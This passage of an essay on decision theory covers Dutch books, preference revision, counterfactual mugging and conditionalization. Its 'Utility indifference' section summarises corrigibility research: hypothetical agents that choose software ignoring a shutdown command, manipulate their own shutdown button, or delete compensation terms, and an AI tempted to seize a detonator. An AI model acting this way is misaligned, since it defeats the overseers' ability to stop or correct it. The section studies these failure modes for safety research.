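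For example, a ticket might pay 100 units if there is a flood. When the agent is thinking about bets, it uses its old credence, so it values the ticket at 20 and will buy one for 19. When it is thinking about its house, it uses its new credence, so it values the same ticket at 5 and will sell one for 6. If it does both, it pays 19, receives 6 and has no ticket left, so it loses 13 units whether or not there is a flood. It can make both trades at the same moment, whereas the dealer in the first section had to wait for the walker to change its mind between morning and afternoon.

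### A test for conflicting choices

For any finite list of choices, there is a way to check whether one set of credences could account for them all. Hold the agent's utilities fixed and treat each choice as a swap of one option for another. Write xᵢ(s) for the utility that the agent gains from swap i in state s, which is negative if it loses. Exactly one of the following is true:

- There are credences P for which every swap has an expected gain of at least zero: Σ P(s) xᵢ(s) ≥ 0, summed over states, for every i.
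- There are multiples yᵢ ≥ 0 for which the swaps together lose in every state: Σ yᵢ xᵢ(s) < 0, summed over swaps, for every s.

The two alternatives can't both be true. If each swap has an expected gain of at least zero, so does any combination of them, but a combination that loses in every state has an expected loss on any credences. The proof that one of them must be true is geometrical. Each swap is represented as a point whose coordinates are its gains in the various states. If no combination of the swaps lies in the region where every coordinate is negative, a flat surface through the origin separates the combinations from that region, and the surface's slope gives the credences.

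Buying the flood ticket for 19 gains 81 if there is a flood and loses 19 otherwise, which makes sense only if the agent's credence in a flood is at least 0.19. Selling it for 6 loses 94 if there is a flood and gains 6 otherwise, which makes sense only if that credence is at most 0.06. No credence meets both conditions, and an agent that makes both trades loses 13 whether or not there is a flood.

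Similar reasoning works when there is no uncertainty and the unknowns are values instead of credences. *The uses of alternatives in economic theory* (Border, 2020) uses a theorem of this type to show that a finite set of choices fits some utility function if and only if the preferences they reveal contain no cycles. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example with fruit in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange. Her first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples, and her last only if it is worth at most 3. If she hadn't traded, she would have 3 more apples. Yudkowsky presents such examples as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and the theorem does exist for finite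 lists of swaps like these.

The test doesn't require the agent to have an exact price for everything. An agent passes if it buys the flood ticket at 10 or less, sells it at 15 or more and does nothing in between, since any credence from 0.1 to 0.15 fits those choices. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) explains that the mathematician Bruno de Finetti asked people for their prices for gambles, while Williams, in a later version of the theory, asked only which gambles they would accept.

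Holding utilities fixed is a less serious restriction than it might look after the last section, which showed how easily a difference in utility can pass for a difference in belief. Nau (1995), in *Coherent decision analysis with inseparable probabilities and utilities*, finds that small bets for money reveal an agent's probabilities only as distorted by its marginal utility for money (how much an extra dollar matters to it). Financial traders use this distortion to simplify the mathematics, pricing assets as if losses were more likely than they believe. The ticket trades are a mistake even with the distortion, because if money matters more in a flood, it matters more for both the purchase and the sale, and the two trades still lose money in both states.

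The test applies to choices, and conflicting credences needn't produce conflicting choices. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, argues that a person's credences can violate the rules of probability without committing them to bets that guarantee a loss. In an example from *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the result depends on how the person uses their credences. Someone has a credence of 0.6 in heads and 0.7 in tails, and we offer them 0.8 of an apple, however the coin lands, in exchange for a whole one. They value the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples and accept, losing 0.2 of an apple. But if they valued keeping the apple in the same way, it would come to 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3, and they would keep it. So an agent with two outlooks loses only if it acts on both.

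### How far the incoherence spreads

An agent that edits only its credence in a flood may find that the new credence conflicts with others it has left alone, such as its credence that the river will burst its banks and its credence that the house will flood if that happens. Suppose, borrowing prices from another of Yudkowsky's examples, that the agent would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the river bursts its banks. It would also pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the house floods, refundable if the river stays within its banks, and 20 cents for a ticket worth $1 if both happen. Each price is reasonable alone, but the first two imply that the third should be 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 cents. If the agent will also sell at these prices, a dealer can sell it ten of each of the first two tickets and buy ten of the third. The dealer then makes $4 if the river stays within its banks and $1 if it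 bursts them.

The 2015 post *Utility vs Probability*, by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, prompted a discussion of this danger. Armstrong was wary of changing probabilities because related probabilities would have to change too, while changing utilities seemed automatically consistent. A commenter replied that one can raise the probability of an event consistently by raising the probability of every world in which it happens by the same factor. This does prevent the incoherence, but changing a belief about floods this way also changes beliefs about rivers, rainfall and the neighbours' cellars.

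Some incoherence might spread further than this. If the agent values a flood ticket at 20 and also at 5, it will accept a chain of trades that takes it from 20 units to 5. If it would also give 20 units for a coat, the coat is worth 5 to it as well, and so is anything it would swap for a coat. Repeating the two ticket trades eight times costs it 104, which is more than an uninsured flood cost it originally. On this argument, one incoherent comparison makes all the others incoherent, much as a contradiction in logic implies every statement.

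In practice, an agent often can't complete the chain of exchanges. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives another example, in which Robert, a hospital administrator, can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one life or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three. If he buys the transplant and turns down the machines, he is paying far more for one life than he refuses to pay for others, and the same money could have bought ten machines and saved 30 lives. But if a donor had given the million only for transplants, Robert couldn't move the money, and his inconsistent prices wouldn't lose any lives. Similarly, an agent with separate outlooks for its house and its bets is safe as long as it can't exchange what it holds in one area for what it holds in the other, which flood tickets let it do because they belong to both.

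The agent might also notice the loop and refuse the trade that completes it. This limits the loss, but the agent then stops acting on one of its two outlooks, at least for that trade.

The argument for unlimited spread is an awkward basis for recommending coherence. If the agent's evaluations permit any comparison, it can judge each round of trades to be a series of improvements as well as a loss, and it has as much reason to become less coherent as to become more coherent. An agent whose incoherence stays in one area is better placed to see the problem, because it can use its settled values in other areas to judge that losing 13 units is bad.

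### Utility indifference

AI researchers have tried to use compensating utilities and have recorded what went wrong. In their proposals, the designer rather than the agent makes the change. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI wired to explosives, with a human ready to set them off if it misbehaves. An AI that wants to keep pursuing its goals has a reason to seize the detonator, and Armstrong wanted to remove that reason without having to understand the AI's other values.

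In Armstrong's scheme, the detonator triggers a quantum measurement, and the explosives go off if the result is 1 but not if it is 0. The designer adds a constant to the AI's utility in the worlds where the result is 1, so that the AI's expected utility is the same for either result. Its expected utility then doesn't depend on how likely a 1 is, and the designer can make a 1 almost certain.

The first version used one constant for all those worlds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom found a flaw in it, which Armstrong explains in the post *AI indifference through utility manipulation*. For example, an AI might face four equally likely worlds. The first two have result 0 and utilities of 2 and 0, and the last two have result 1 and utilities of 0. Adding 1 to the utilities of the last two gives both results an average utility of 1. But if the AI learns something that rules out the second and fourth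 worlds, it expects a utility of 2 from result 0 and 1 from result 1, so it is no longer indifferent to the detonator. Armstrong fixed this by calculating a separate constant for every history the AI might have observed before the measurement.

A commenter pointed out that the designer could get the same behaviour by making the AI certain that the result will be 0. Armstrong agreed but thought it unwise to have an AI believe that an event is impossible, especially if it might later discover that the event had happened. *Utility vs Probability* makes the general point that doubling the utilities at stake in an event has the same effect on an AI's choices as doubling the event's odds, provided that the AI can't influence the event. This reverses the use of state weights, since utilities here take the place of credences.

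Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, study a version with a shutdown button. The agent takes an action a, sees whether its programmers have pressed the button, and then acts again. It has one utility function for normal operation, U_N, and another for shutting down, U_S, which they combine as follows:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does

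f(a) = E[U_N given no press, after a] − E[U_S given a press, after a]

E is the agent's expectation. Without f, the agent would try to prevent a button press if it expected less from shutting down than from carrying on, and try to provoke one if it expected more. Adding f keeps the two expectations equal whatever the agent's first action. Since f doesn't depend on the second action, the agent still shuts down when somebody presses the button.

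The term works as designed, but it also changes other choices. Until it sees whether the button has been pressed, the agent behaves exactly like a U_N-maximizer that is certain nobody will press it. It therefore won't give up any utility to keep its own shutdown working. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery. A program that stops the machines on command is worth 10 to it if nobody presses the button and 2 if somebody does, while a slightly cheaper program that ignores the command is worth 10.1 and −50. If somebody presses the button, the term adds 8 to the value of the first program and 60.1 to the value of the second. The agent therefore expects 10 from the first and 10.1 from the second whether or not anybody presses the button, so it chooses the program that ignores the command.

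The agent can also gain by arranging for somebody or something to press the button after bad news. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a coin is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin has an expected utility of 5. But the agent can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. If the button is not pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the agent expects 10 given no press, and the added term raises the value of a press to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, because it expects 10 with the arm and only 5 without it.

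This trick doesn't work on Armstrong's version. A commenter on *AI indifference through utility manipulation* suggested buying a lottery ticket and arranging to die if it loses. Armstrong answered that the correction compares only worlds with the same history up to the measurement, so a ticket that loses in one also loses in the other. The coin trick works in the other model because the agent learns in a single observation how the coin landed and whether anybody pressed the button, and the term averages over both. A commenter on the post *Double indifference is better indifference* proposed asking what would have happened if something had stopped the press, instead of what to expect on learning that nobody pressed the button. Stopping the press wouldn't have changed how the coin landed, so both plans would be worth 5.

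The failure to protect the shutdown mechanism is harder to fix. Soares and colleagues trace it to a conflict between two of their aims, since an agent that acts exactly like a U_N-maximizer until somebody presses the button won't make sacrifices in advance to shut down properly. A wiki article, also titled *Utility indifference*, describes an alternative that gives U_N and U_S fixed weights of 0.75 and 0.25. That agent cares about shutting down properly, but it acts as if the chance of a press were 25 percent, whatever the evidence.

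Each of these agents is coherent at any given time, because it maximizes the expectation of a single utility function on a single set of credences. But the function is odd, because its utilities vary with the option under consideration, as they had to in the repaired exercise case. In the coin example, shutting down after tails is worth 10 to the agent if its own arm pressed the button, but a shutdown is worth only 5 on average if the programmers pressed it while the agent watched.

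Compensation works better when the designer wants to change an agent's goal partway through a task. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a robot whose job is to give wristbands to adults at a concert and later serve drinks to anyone wearing one. If the robot maximizes the sum of its rewards for both jobs, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. Its average reward is then 0.99 per customer, against about 0.5 if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough. The designer can instead add a compensating reward at the changeover, equal to what the robot could still have expected under its first reward minus what it now expects under the second. The robot then gains nothing from handing out extra wristbands, and it does both jobs as intended. But the robot also expects neither to gain nor to lose by deleting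 the compensation, so if it can modify itself, it has no reason to keep it. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest making the compensation cancel slightly less than all of the second reward, which would give the robot a small reason to keep it.

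## Why an agent might change itself to secure one choice

In the concert example, a designer changes the robot's rewards. An agent can also have reasons to change its own values, because people sometimes reward it for its values or dispositions, regardless of what it then does. The post *Algorithm-dependent problems with self-modification* describes a case in which your mother offers to pay for lunch if you make yourself so disgusted by eating animals that you become a vegetarian, and she can tell when you are lying. You decline because, by your present tastes, one free lunch isn't worth giving up meat at every later meal.

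The offer would be more tempting if you could limit the change to one choice you would probably never have to make. Philosophers have studied several cases like this, in which an agent benefits from being disposed to make a choice even though making it does no good. In these cases the agent changes itself so that it will make a choice it would otherwise reject, whereas the local changes in the last section preserved a choice the agent was already making.

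### Intentions that pay

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978) imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, since its rival would probably learn of a bluff through leaks or spies. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill millions of innocent people for very little benefit, so the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to do it. The intention is still useful, because if it prevents the attack, the nation will not have to retaliate.

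Kavka argues that a rational and morally good agent can't form the intention to retaliate. To intend something rationally, an agent needs reasons for doing it, and this agent knows that its reasons against retaliating would outweigh its reasons for it. It could instead hand the decision to someone vengeful, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. If neither were available, it could try to make itself vengeful, perhaps through a programme of re-education. Kavka concludes that a good agent might be right to corrupt itself on purpose.

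*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a billionaire who will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks your intention, and you don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money. The contract forbids hypnosis and arrangements such as promising your fortune to a political party you hate if you don't drink.

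You would happily be ill for a day in return for a million dollars. But you know tonight that by tomorrow afternoon the money will either be in your account or not. You will then have no reason to drink the toxin and a good reason not to, so it seems you can't intend to drink it. Kavka compares intentions to beliefs, which we also can't adopt just because having them would benefit us.

Cooperation can raise the same difficulty. Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) adapts a story from Hume about two farmers. The first farmer's crops ripen a week before the second's, and both would do better harvesting the two fields together than working alone. But the first farmer is about to retire to Florida and, once helped, would gain nothing by helping in return. The second farmer, a good judge of sincerity, sees this and does not help. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, like the game between twins in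 an earlier section, except that one player can read the other's motives before acting. The first farmer would do better as someone who returned favours, because the second would then help.

### Adopting a preference because it is useful to have

MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, keeps the standard view that a rational agent does whatever best serves the preferences it has when it acts. MacIntosh argues that in cases like these, the agent should also apply that view to its preferences, and adopt new ones if having them would best serve the ones it has now.

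Suppose a leader cares only about minimizing harm, an attack would do 50 units of harm, and retaliating would do another 50 (figures adapted from MacIntosh). If the leader would not retaliate, the enemy is certain to attack, so the expected harm is 50. If the leader would retaliate, the chance of an attack falls to 1 percent, and the expected harm is 0.01 × 100 = 1. To minimize expected harm, the leader should therefore make itself prefer retaliating if attacked. If the enemy attacks anyway, the leader retaliates because it now prefers to, so it never acts against the preferences it has at the time.

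We usually think there are three kinds of reason to prefer something: it is good in itself, it has a feature we already like, or it leads to something we already want. MacIntosh adds a fourth, that *preferring* it may lead to something we already want. For example, a teenager who wants to be accepted may find that only people who don't care about approval are accepted, and so stop caring about it.

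The new preference should differ from the old one as little as possible. The leader should go on minimizing harm except when attacked by an enemy that the leader's readiness to retaliate could have deterred. The leader should not start to enjoy harm. Similarly, someone offered the million dollars should go on avoiding nausea except when they had to commit to it to win the money.

### Objections to changing one's preferences

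MacIntosh argues that a leader who hates harm can coherently want to inflict it. The leader replaces one complete ranking with another, in which retaliating against a deterrable attacker comes above holding back, rather than adding a desire to retaliate to an unchanged desire to avoid harm. The toxin case raises a further problem, because the nausea the toxin causes feels just like any other. MacIntosh answers that the drinker's preference is about a larger package, which includes the previous night's intention and the million dollars.

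This makes the new preferences coherent at a given time by describing outcomes more finely. The same method could make the Allais choices coherent, or any other choices, so coherence alone does little to show that a new preference is reasonable. MacIntosh also requires that adopting the preference serve the preferences the agent had before.

Another objection is that the leader adopted its preference only as a means of deterrence, so it should drop the preference once deterrence has failed. MacIntosh thinks this confuses the reason for having a preference with what is preferred. The leader acquired the preference for an instrumental reason, but it now prefers retaliation as an end in itself. It no longer holds its old ranking, so it has no motive to return to it.

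But perhaps the argument shows only that it would be good to prefer retaliating, not that retaliating is preferable. A rational leader would then *want* to prefer it without preferring it. MacIntosh replies that in these unusual cases a good argument for having a preference is also an argument for the thing preferred, so a fully rational agent's preferences would change automatically, as its beliefs do when it sees new evidence. This reply more or less assumes the point in dispute. As a fallback, MacIntosh suggests that the leader could use conditioning and take its drawbacks into account. Conditioning is enough for an agent that can edit its own values, but it won't win the million dollars, because the contract forbids such methods.

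In comments on MacIntosh's paper, Kavka also worried that if each preference is justified only by its usefulness to an earlier one, nothing explains why satisfying any of them should matter. MacIntosh replied that a basic preference needs no justification to matter to the person who has it. For example, someone born liking chocolate already cares about getting it.

The charge of bad faith is harder to answer. If someone paid you to believe that the earth is flat, and you managed to believe it, you would be irrational, because beliefs should follow evidence. MacIntosh thinks there is no comparable standard for basic preferences. The only possible standard is the agent's previous preferences, and the change served those. It did, but carrying out the retaliation would still go against them. Before the change, the leader would have approved of becoming someone who would retaliate, while hoping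 that the retaliation would never happen.

MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, goes further and argues that there can be no aim that a rational agent must always keep. Suppose a theory requires you always to act to reduce harm and never to intend to cause it. If visiting a hypnotist would give you an intention to cause harm that deters an attack, the first rule requires the visit and the second forbids it, so the theory contradicts itself. But this follows only if a ban on having an intention also bans doing anything that would produce it. Kavka thinks it doesn't, since a good agent can be right to start a process that will make the agent worse. Someone who holds that view can say that the visit is rational even though the resulting intention is not.

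### Keeping one's values and changing how one chooses

Gauthier wanted the same results without any change of aims. On the theory he defended in the 1980s, it is rational to adopt whichever disposition best serves your aims, and then to act on it even when the act does not serve them. The leader can therefore rationally threaten and retaliate, and the farmer can rationally promise help and give it. *Assure and Threaten* adds the condition that carrying out the intention must leave you better off than if you had never formed it. The farmer meets this condition because two shared harvests are better than working alone. Someone who drinks the toxin also meets it, since a day's illness with a million dollars is better than neither. The leader does not, because being attacked and retaliating leaves the nation worse off than being attacked without having made a threat.

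MacIntosh objects that these dispositions won't last. Suppose the first farmer's field is already harvested and someone offers them a pill that removes the disposition to return help. On Gauthier's account, the farmer still aims for their own life to go well, so they would take the pill to save themselves a week's work. The second farmer can foresee this and won't help. A farmer who had come to value returning help would refuse the pill, because it would stop them from doing what they wanted. Gauthier once suggested to MacIntosh that someone whose commitments would lapse like this never had the most useful disposition. MacIntosh agrees, but thinks that only a change of aim could produce a disposition that lasts.

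The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed resolute choice, in which an agent adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and then follows it because it is the plan, even when it would otherwise act differently. MacIntosh was unsure whether McClennen's agents change their preferences or only resolve to act differently, and he denied that a resolution alone can make it rational to act against one's preferences. If it could, resolving would have an advantage over changing values, because an agent could drink one glass of toxin and keep the same attitude to nausea as before.

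These proposals also depend on how well other people can read the agent. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) examines Gauthier's earlier theory when people can read each other's dispositions only partly. Franssen finds that the argument for the theory works for one person joining a population of simple rule-followers, but that when two rational actors meet, both will adopt the cooperative disposition only under very demanding assumptions.

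### Three ways to pay a predictor

The toxin drinker ends up rich, but the person who pays in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a problem Vladimir Nesov posted online, gets nothing in return. An honest and highly reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. (Nesov's version uses larger sums and swaps heads and tails.) You learn all this only after the coin has landed heads and the predictor is asking for your money.

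Before the toss, the policy of paying was worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45, and refusing was worth nothing. After heads, paying loses $10 and gains nothing. An agent that wants to be someone who pays could change its credences, start to value what would have happened on tails, or start to value paying for its own sake. All three changes lead it to pay, but they affect its other decisions differently.

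The agent sees heads but keeps its credence in heads at 1/2. It also believes that its choice determines what the predictor would do on tails, so it still values paying at $45. But the same credence leads it to misjudge other bets on the coin. If the coin lands tails and someone then offers it a ticket that pays $10 on heads, the ticket is certain to be worthless, but the agent values it at $5 and will pay $4 for it.

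The agent can avoid this by using its old credences to choose a policy instead of a single act. The policy "buy the ticket after tails" costs $4 half the time and never wins anything, so it is worth −$2. Wei Dai (2009) introduced this approach, called updateless decision theory (UDT), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. An agent that follows UDT still responds to evidence. In one of Dai's examples, the agent predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn that starts with five red balls and five white ones. The policy with the best average score is to give the proportion of the remaining balls that are red, so after one red ball the agent puts the chance of another at 4/9, just as it would by conditionalizing.

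**Valuing the other branch.** The agent can instead accept that the coin landed heads and care about what would have happened on tails. It has to count the $100 it would have received on tails as part of what makes its actual choice good. Assigning more utility to money on tails is not enough, because the agent now has zero credence in tails and no finite utility can offset that. If it cares about a dollar in that branch w times as much as a dollar it actually has, it pays the $10 when 100w > 10, or w > 0.1.

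This agent won't buy the worthless ticket, since buying it after tails wins nothing in either branch. But suppose w is 1 and the coin had only a 1 percent chance of landing tails. The agent would still pay on heads, although before the toss the policy of paying was worth 0.01 × 100 − 0.99 × 10 = −$8.90. To avoid such mistakes, it has to weight what happens in each branch by its credence before the toss, and then it chooses as UDT would. The post *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) points out that caring about the other branch doesn't help an agent that follows causal decision theory, because paying after heads can't cause anything to happen on tails.

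The same post considers two other reasons to pay. An agent might have already committed to doing whatever it would have wanted to commit to, but this gives it no reason to pay if the predictor arrives before it makes that commitment. Or it might suspect that it is a simulation the predictor is running to make its prediction, in which case paying could earn the real agent $100. This second reason requires no change of values, but it also means that the predictor may be lying about the coin.

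**Valuing payment.** Finally, the agent can come to like paying when someone makes this request. This doesn't require unusual credences, an interest in other branches or a view about what its choice indicates, so even a causal agent can do it. But the agent will also pay impostors who tell the same story but have predicted nothing and would never have given it $100.

| | Genuine predictor, after heads | Ticket on heads, after tails | Known impostor |
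|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a credence of 1/2 in heads | pays | buys | refuses |
| Values the other branch | pays | refuses | refuses |
| Values payment itself | pays | refuses | pays |

By the agent's original values, the liking for paying is worth $45 before the toss, minus $10 for every impostor the agent will meet. It is still worth $5 with four impostors, but with five it loses $5 and the agent would have done better not to change.

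### Drawing the preference more narrowly

The obvious fix is for the agent to value paying only when the prediction is real. When a commenter pointed out that some other being might reward people for refusing, Nesov replied that you commit yourself to paying only in "exactly the situation I described". This resembles MacIntosh's advice to change as little as possible. An agent that could always recognise a genuine predictor would refuse every impostor and keep the full $45.

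But the agent would need to know that the predictor would have given it $100 on tails, and that the gift depended on a prediction about the agent itself. After heads, neither event has happened, so it has to rely on other evidence, such as watching the predictor pay other people after tails. If it can't tell who is genuine, it should pay as long as more than a tenth of the people who ask are. Each payment costs $10, and each genuine request on heads is matched, on average, by a $100 gift on tails. (The limit of four impostors reflects the same calculation. A genuine predictor asks only half the time, so with 4.5 impostors for every toss, exactly a tenth of requests are genuine.)

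The leader has a similar problem, because it should retaliate only against an enemy that it could have deterred. Suppose 10 percent of possible enemies will attack whatever the leader does, and the rest attack 1 percent of the time if they expect retaliation. After an attack, the chance that the enemy was undeterrable is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 92 percent. If the leader retaliates only when it is confident that the enemy was deterrable, it will hardly ever retaliate, and a deterrable enemy who realizes this has little to fear. Retaliating when in doubt, however, will usually kill people for no reason.

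Even an agent that recognizes genuine predictors perfectly must decide how to make paying them better than refusing. Suppose it raises the utility of paying from −10 to 1 and leaves refusing at 0. It now gains whenever a predictor asks for money, so it will look for predictors whose coins have landed heads. If it instead leaves paying at −10 and lowers refusing to −11, it will hide from those predictors. Before the change it had no reason to hide, because it could refuse without losing anything. If the predictor treats hiding as a refusal, the agent would have to make itself dislike hiding as well.

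Other people may also penalize the disposition itself. The commenter's other being, "No-mega", gives money to anyone who would have refused the original predictor. If the gift is $100 and the chance of meeting No-mega instead of the predictor is p, being someone who pays is worth $45(1 − p) and being someone who refuses is worth $100p. Being someone who pays is better only if p is below 9/29, or about 31 percent. A narrower preference doesn't help here, because an agent that meets No-mega has no choice to make.

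## Rules for changing beliefs

The best-developed rule for changing beliefs is that credences should change only by conditionalization. An agent breaks this rule if it sees heads but keeps its credence in heads at 1/2 so that it will pay the predictor. The rule also forbids the walker's rewrite, because the walker has learned nothing and so has nothing to conditionalize on.

### Betting against a planned departure

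The philosopher David Lewis devised the standard argument for the rule, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. The argument shows how a dealer can profit from anyone who plans to respond to evidence in some other way.

The walker starts with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.45 in a dry forecast. By conditionalization, a dry forecast would lower its credence in rain to 0.2. Suppose it plans to lower it only to 0.4, that the dealer knows this, and that small sums of money are worth the same to the walker in any weather. Before the forecast, the dealer proposes two trades:

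- The dealer pays $20 for a slip on which the walker must pay $100 if it rains. If the forecast isn't dry, they cancel the sale and the walker returns the $20.
- The dealer pays the walker $11 if the forecast is dry, and the walker pays the dealer $9 if it isn't.

The walker considers both trades fair. Given a dry forecast, its credence in rain is 0.2, so the slip is worth $20. The other trade has an expected value of 0.45 × 11 − 0.55 × 9 = 0. If the forecast is dry, the dealer offers to sell the slip back for $40, its value at the walker's new credence of 0.4. The dealer has then paid $20 and $11 and received $40, a profit of $9. If the forecast isn't dry, the dealer collects $9 from the other trade. So the walker loses $9 whatever the forecast or the weather.

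In general, let n be P(A | E), the agent's credence in A conditional on E, r the credence in A that it plans to have after learning E, and d its present credence in E. For a slip that pays $1, the dealer's guaranteed profit is

d(r − n)

If r is lower than n, the dealer reverses all the trades. The profit disappears only when r equals n, that is, when the agent plans to conditionalize.

*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) lists the assumptions behind the argument. Exactly one of the things the agent might learn must be true, and the agent must never be mistaken about which one it has learned. The dealer offering the bets must know the agent's plan for changing its beliefs, but doesn't need to know anything about the world that the agent doesn't.

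This walker is coherent both before and after the forecast, unlike the agent that bought and sold flood tickets at the same moment. The philosopher David Christensen therefore objects that the loss shows only that the walker's earlier and later selves disagree, as two people might. He considers it a separate question whether past and future selves have to agree. Briggs answers that agents need some coherence over time to plan and draw inferences.

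### Accuracy instead of money

An agent that never bets might not care how dealers could exploit it. Another kind of argument uses the methods of decision theory but replaces ordinary utility with epistemic utility, which measures how good an agent's beliefs are purely as beliefs, usually by their accuracy, or closeness to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) surveys these arguments. Greaves and Wallace (2006) prove in *Justifying conditionalization* that, under certain conditions, conditionalization is the only updating rule that maximizes expected epistemic utility.

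The walker's forecast shows how this works. One common measure penalizes a credence by the square of its distance from the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. Before the forecast, the walker gives a credence of 0.09 to a dry forecast followed by rain and 0.36 to a dry forecast followed by dry weather. If it plans to have credence r in rain after a dry forecast, that part of the plan has an expected penalty of

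0.09(1 − r)² + 0.36r²

This is 0.09 when r is 0.4 and reaches its minimum, 0.072, when r is 0.2. If the penalty were the distance instead of its square, however, the walker would do best to drop its credence in rain to zero. Defenders of the argument usually exclude such measures by requiring a measure under which any agent whose credences obey the rules of probability expects its own credences to be the most accurate.

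The argument gives the walker a reason not to rewrite its credence even if it will never meet a dealer. But the argument is only about accuracy, so it can't show that an agent would be wrong to give up some accuracy for something else it wants.

### Expecting to change one's mind

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule about the credences an agent expects to have later. Write P₀ for its credences now and P₁ for its credences at some later time. The Reflection principle requires that

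P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

When an agent supposes that it will later have credence r in A, its credence in A under that supposition should be r. Its present credence should therefore equal the average of its possible later credences, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. A walker that plans to conditionalize meets this requirement. It gives a dry forecast a probability of 0.45, and expects to have a credence in rain of 0.2 after a dry forecast and about 0.93 after any other. The weighted average is 0.45 × 0.2 + 0.55 × 0.93, or about 0.6, which is its present credence.

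If the walker is certain that it will edit its credence in rain to 0.2 this afternoon, Reflection requires its credence to be 0.2 already, even though its decision to make the edit is not evidence about the weather.

Philosophers have found many similar counterexamples to Reflection. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, describes someone who is sure that they can't drive safely after ten drinks, and also sure that after ten drinks they will think they can. If they know they will have ten drinks tonight, Reflection requires them to be sure while sober that they will be able to drive safely after the drinks. Christensen imagines a drug, LSQ, that gives people a credence of 0.99 that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows they are about to take it would have to adopt that credence beforehand. William Talbott's counterexample involves forgetting. You are eating spaghetti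 but know that you will later remember only that you have it one night in ten. Reflection would require you to lower your credence that you are eating spaghetti to 0.1 while you are eating it.

Maher shows that if Reflection applied even to beliefs caused by drugs, it would sometimes be irrational not to take the drugs. Suppose you can bet on a coin toss, winning $1 if you are right and losing $2 if you are wrong. You have no idea how the coin will land, so you don't bet. A free and harmless drug would make you certain of one result, though you can't tell in advance which. If you satisfied Reflection, you would now expect whatever the drug made you believe to be true, so you would expect to win $1 by taking it. But taking the drug amounts to betting at random, which loses 50 cents on average.

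### The bet against Reflection

These examples are harder to accept because a dealer can also exploit people who violate Reflection, using the same kind of trades as in Lewis's argument. In Maher's simple version, you think there is a 1/2 chance that you will have ten drinks tonight. A bookmaker offers you a bet in which you win 2 units of utility if you drink and can't drive safely, lose 2 if you drink and can, and lose 1 if you don't drink. You are sure that you couldn't drive safely after ten drinks, so you value the bet at 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and accept it. If you do drink, the bookmaker offers you a second bet, in which you win 1 if you can drive safely and lose 3 if you can't. By then you are sure that you can, so you accept that bet too. You lose 1 overall in every case.

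Maher replies that if you know accepting the first bet will lead to the second, you know you will lose 1, so you refuse the first bet. Maher thinks Lewis's argument for conditionalization fails for the same reason, since a walker that foresaw buying the slip back for $40 would refuse to sell it for $20.

This defence works only if refusing the first bet prevents the second. If the bookmaker will offer the second bet to anyone who is drunk, refusing the first leaves you with a 1/2 chance of losing 3, an expected loss of 1.5. Accepting it limits the loss to 1, so you would knowingly accept both bets and lose for certain. But it is hard to see what you have done wrong while sober, since you are only limiting the loss from a foolish bet you expect to make when drunk.

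Briggs uses this thought to distinguish incoherence from self-doubt. Someone who believes both that it is raining and that it isn't is incoherent, because the two beliefs can't both be true. Someone who suspects that they have contradictory beliefs somewhere only doubts themselves, and they may well be right. To tell which of these a Dutch book reveals, Briggs asks whether the bets that the agent's actual credences support would lose in every possible world, including worlds where the agent's credences are different. If you stay sober tonight, you make only the first bet and lose 1. That bet would have paid you 2 if you had got drunk, and you would have lost overall only because the drink would also have made you accept the second bet. The bets against an agent that violates Reflection therefore reveal self-doubt. The bets against an agent that doesn't conditionalize reveal incoherence, because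 they lose in every world in which the agent has learned what it thinks it has.

So a walker that expects to rewrite its credences is not at fault for expecting it, though it will break the rule when it goes ahead. Briggs requires Reflection only of agents that are certain they will conditionalize on true evidence. For everyone else, Briggs derives a corrected formula from the rules of probability:

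P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − D

D is how much the agent expects its later credence to exceed the credence it would reach by conditionalizing on true evidence. If the walker is certain that it will set its credence in rain to 0.2 without any evidence, D is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. The formula then gives 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, so the walker should ignore its future credence and keep its present one.

### Agents that can't read their own credences

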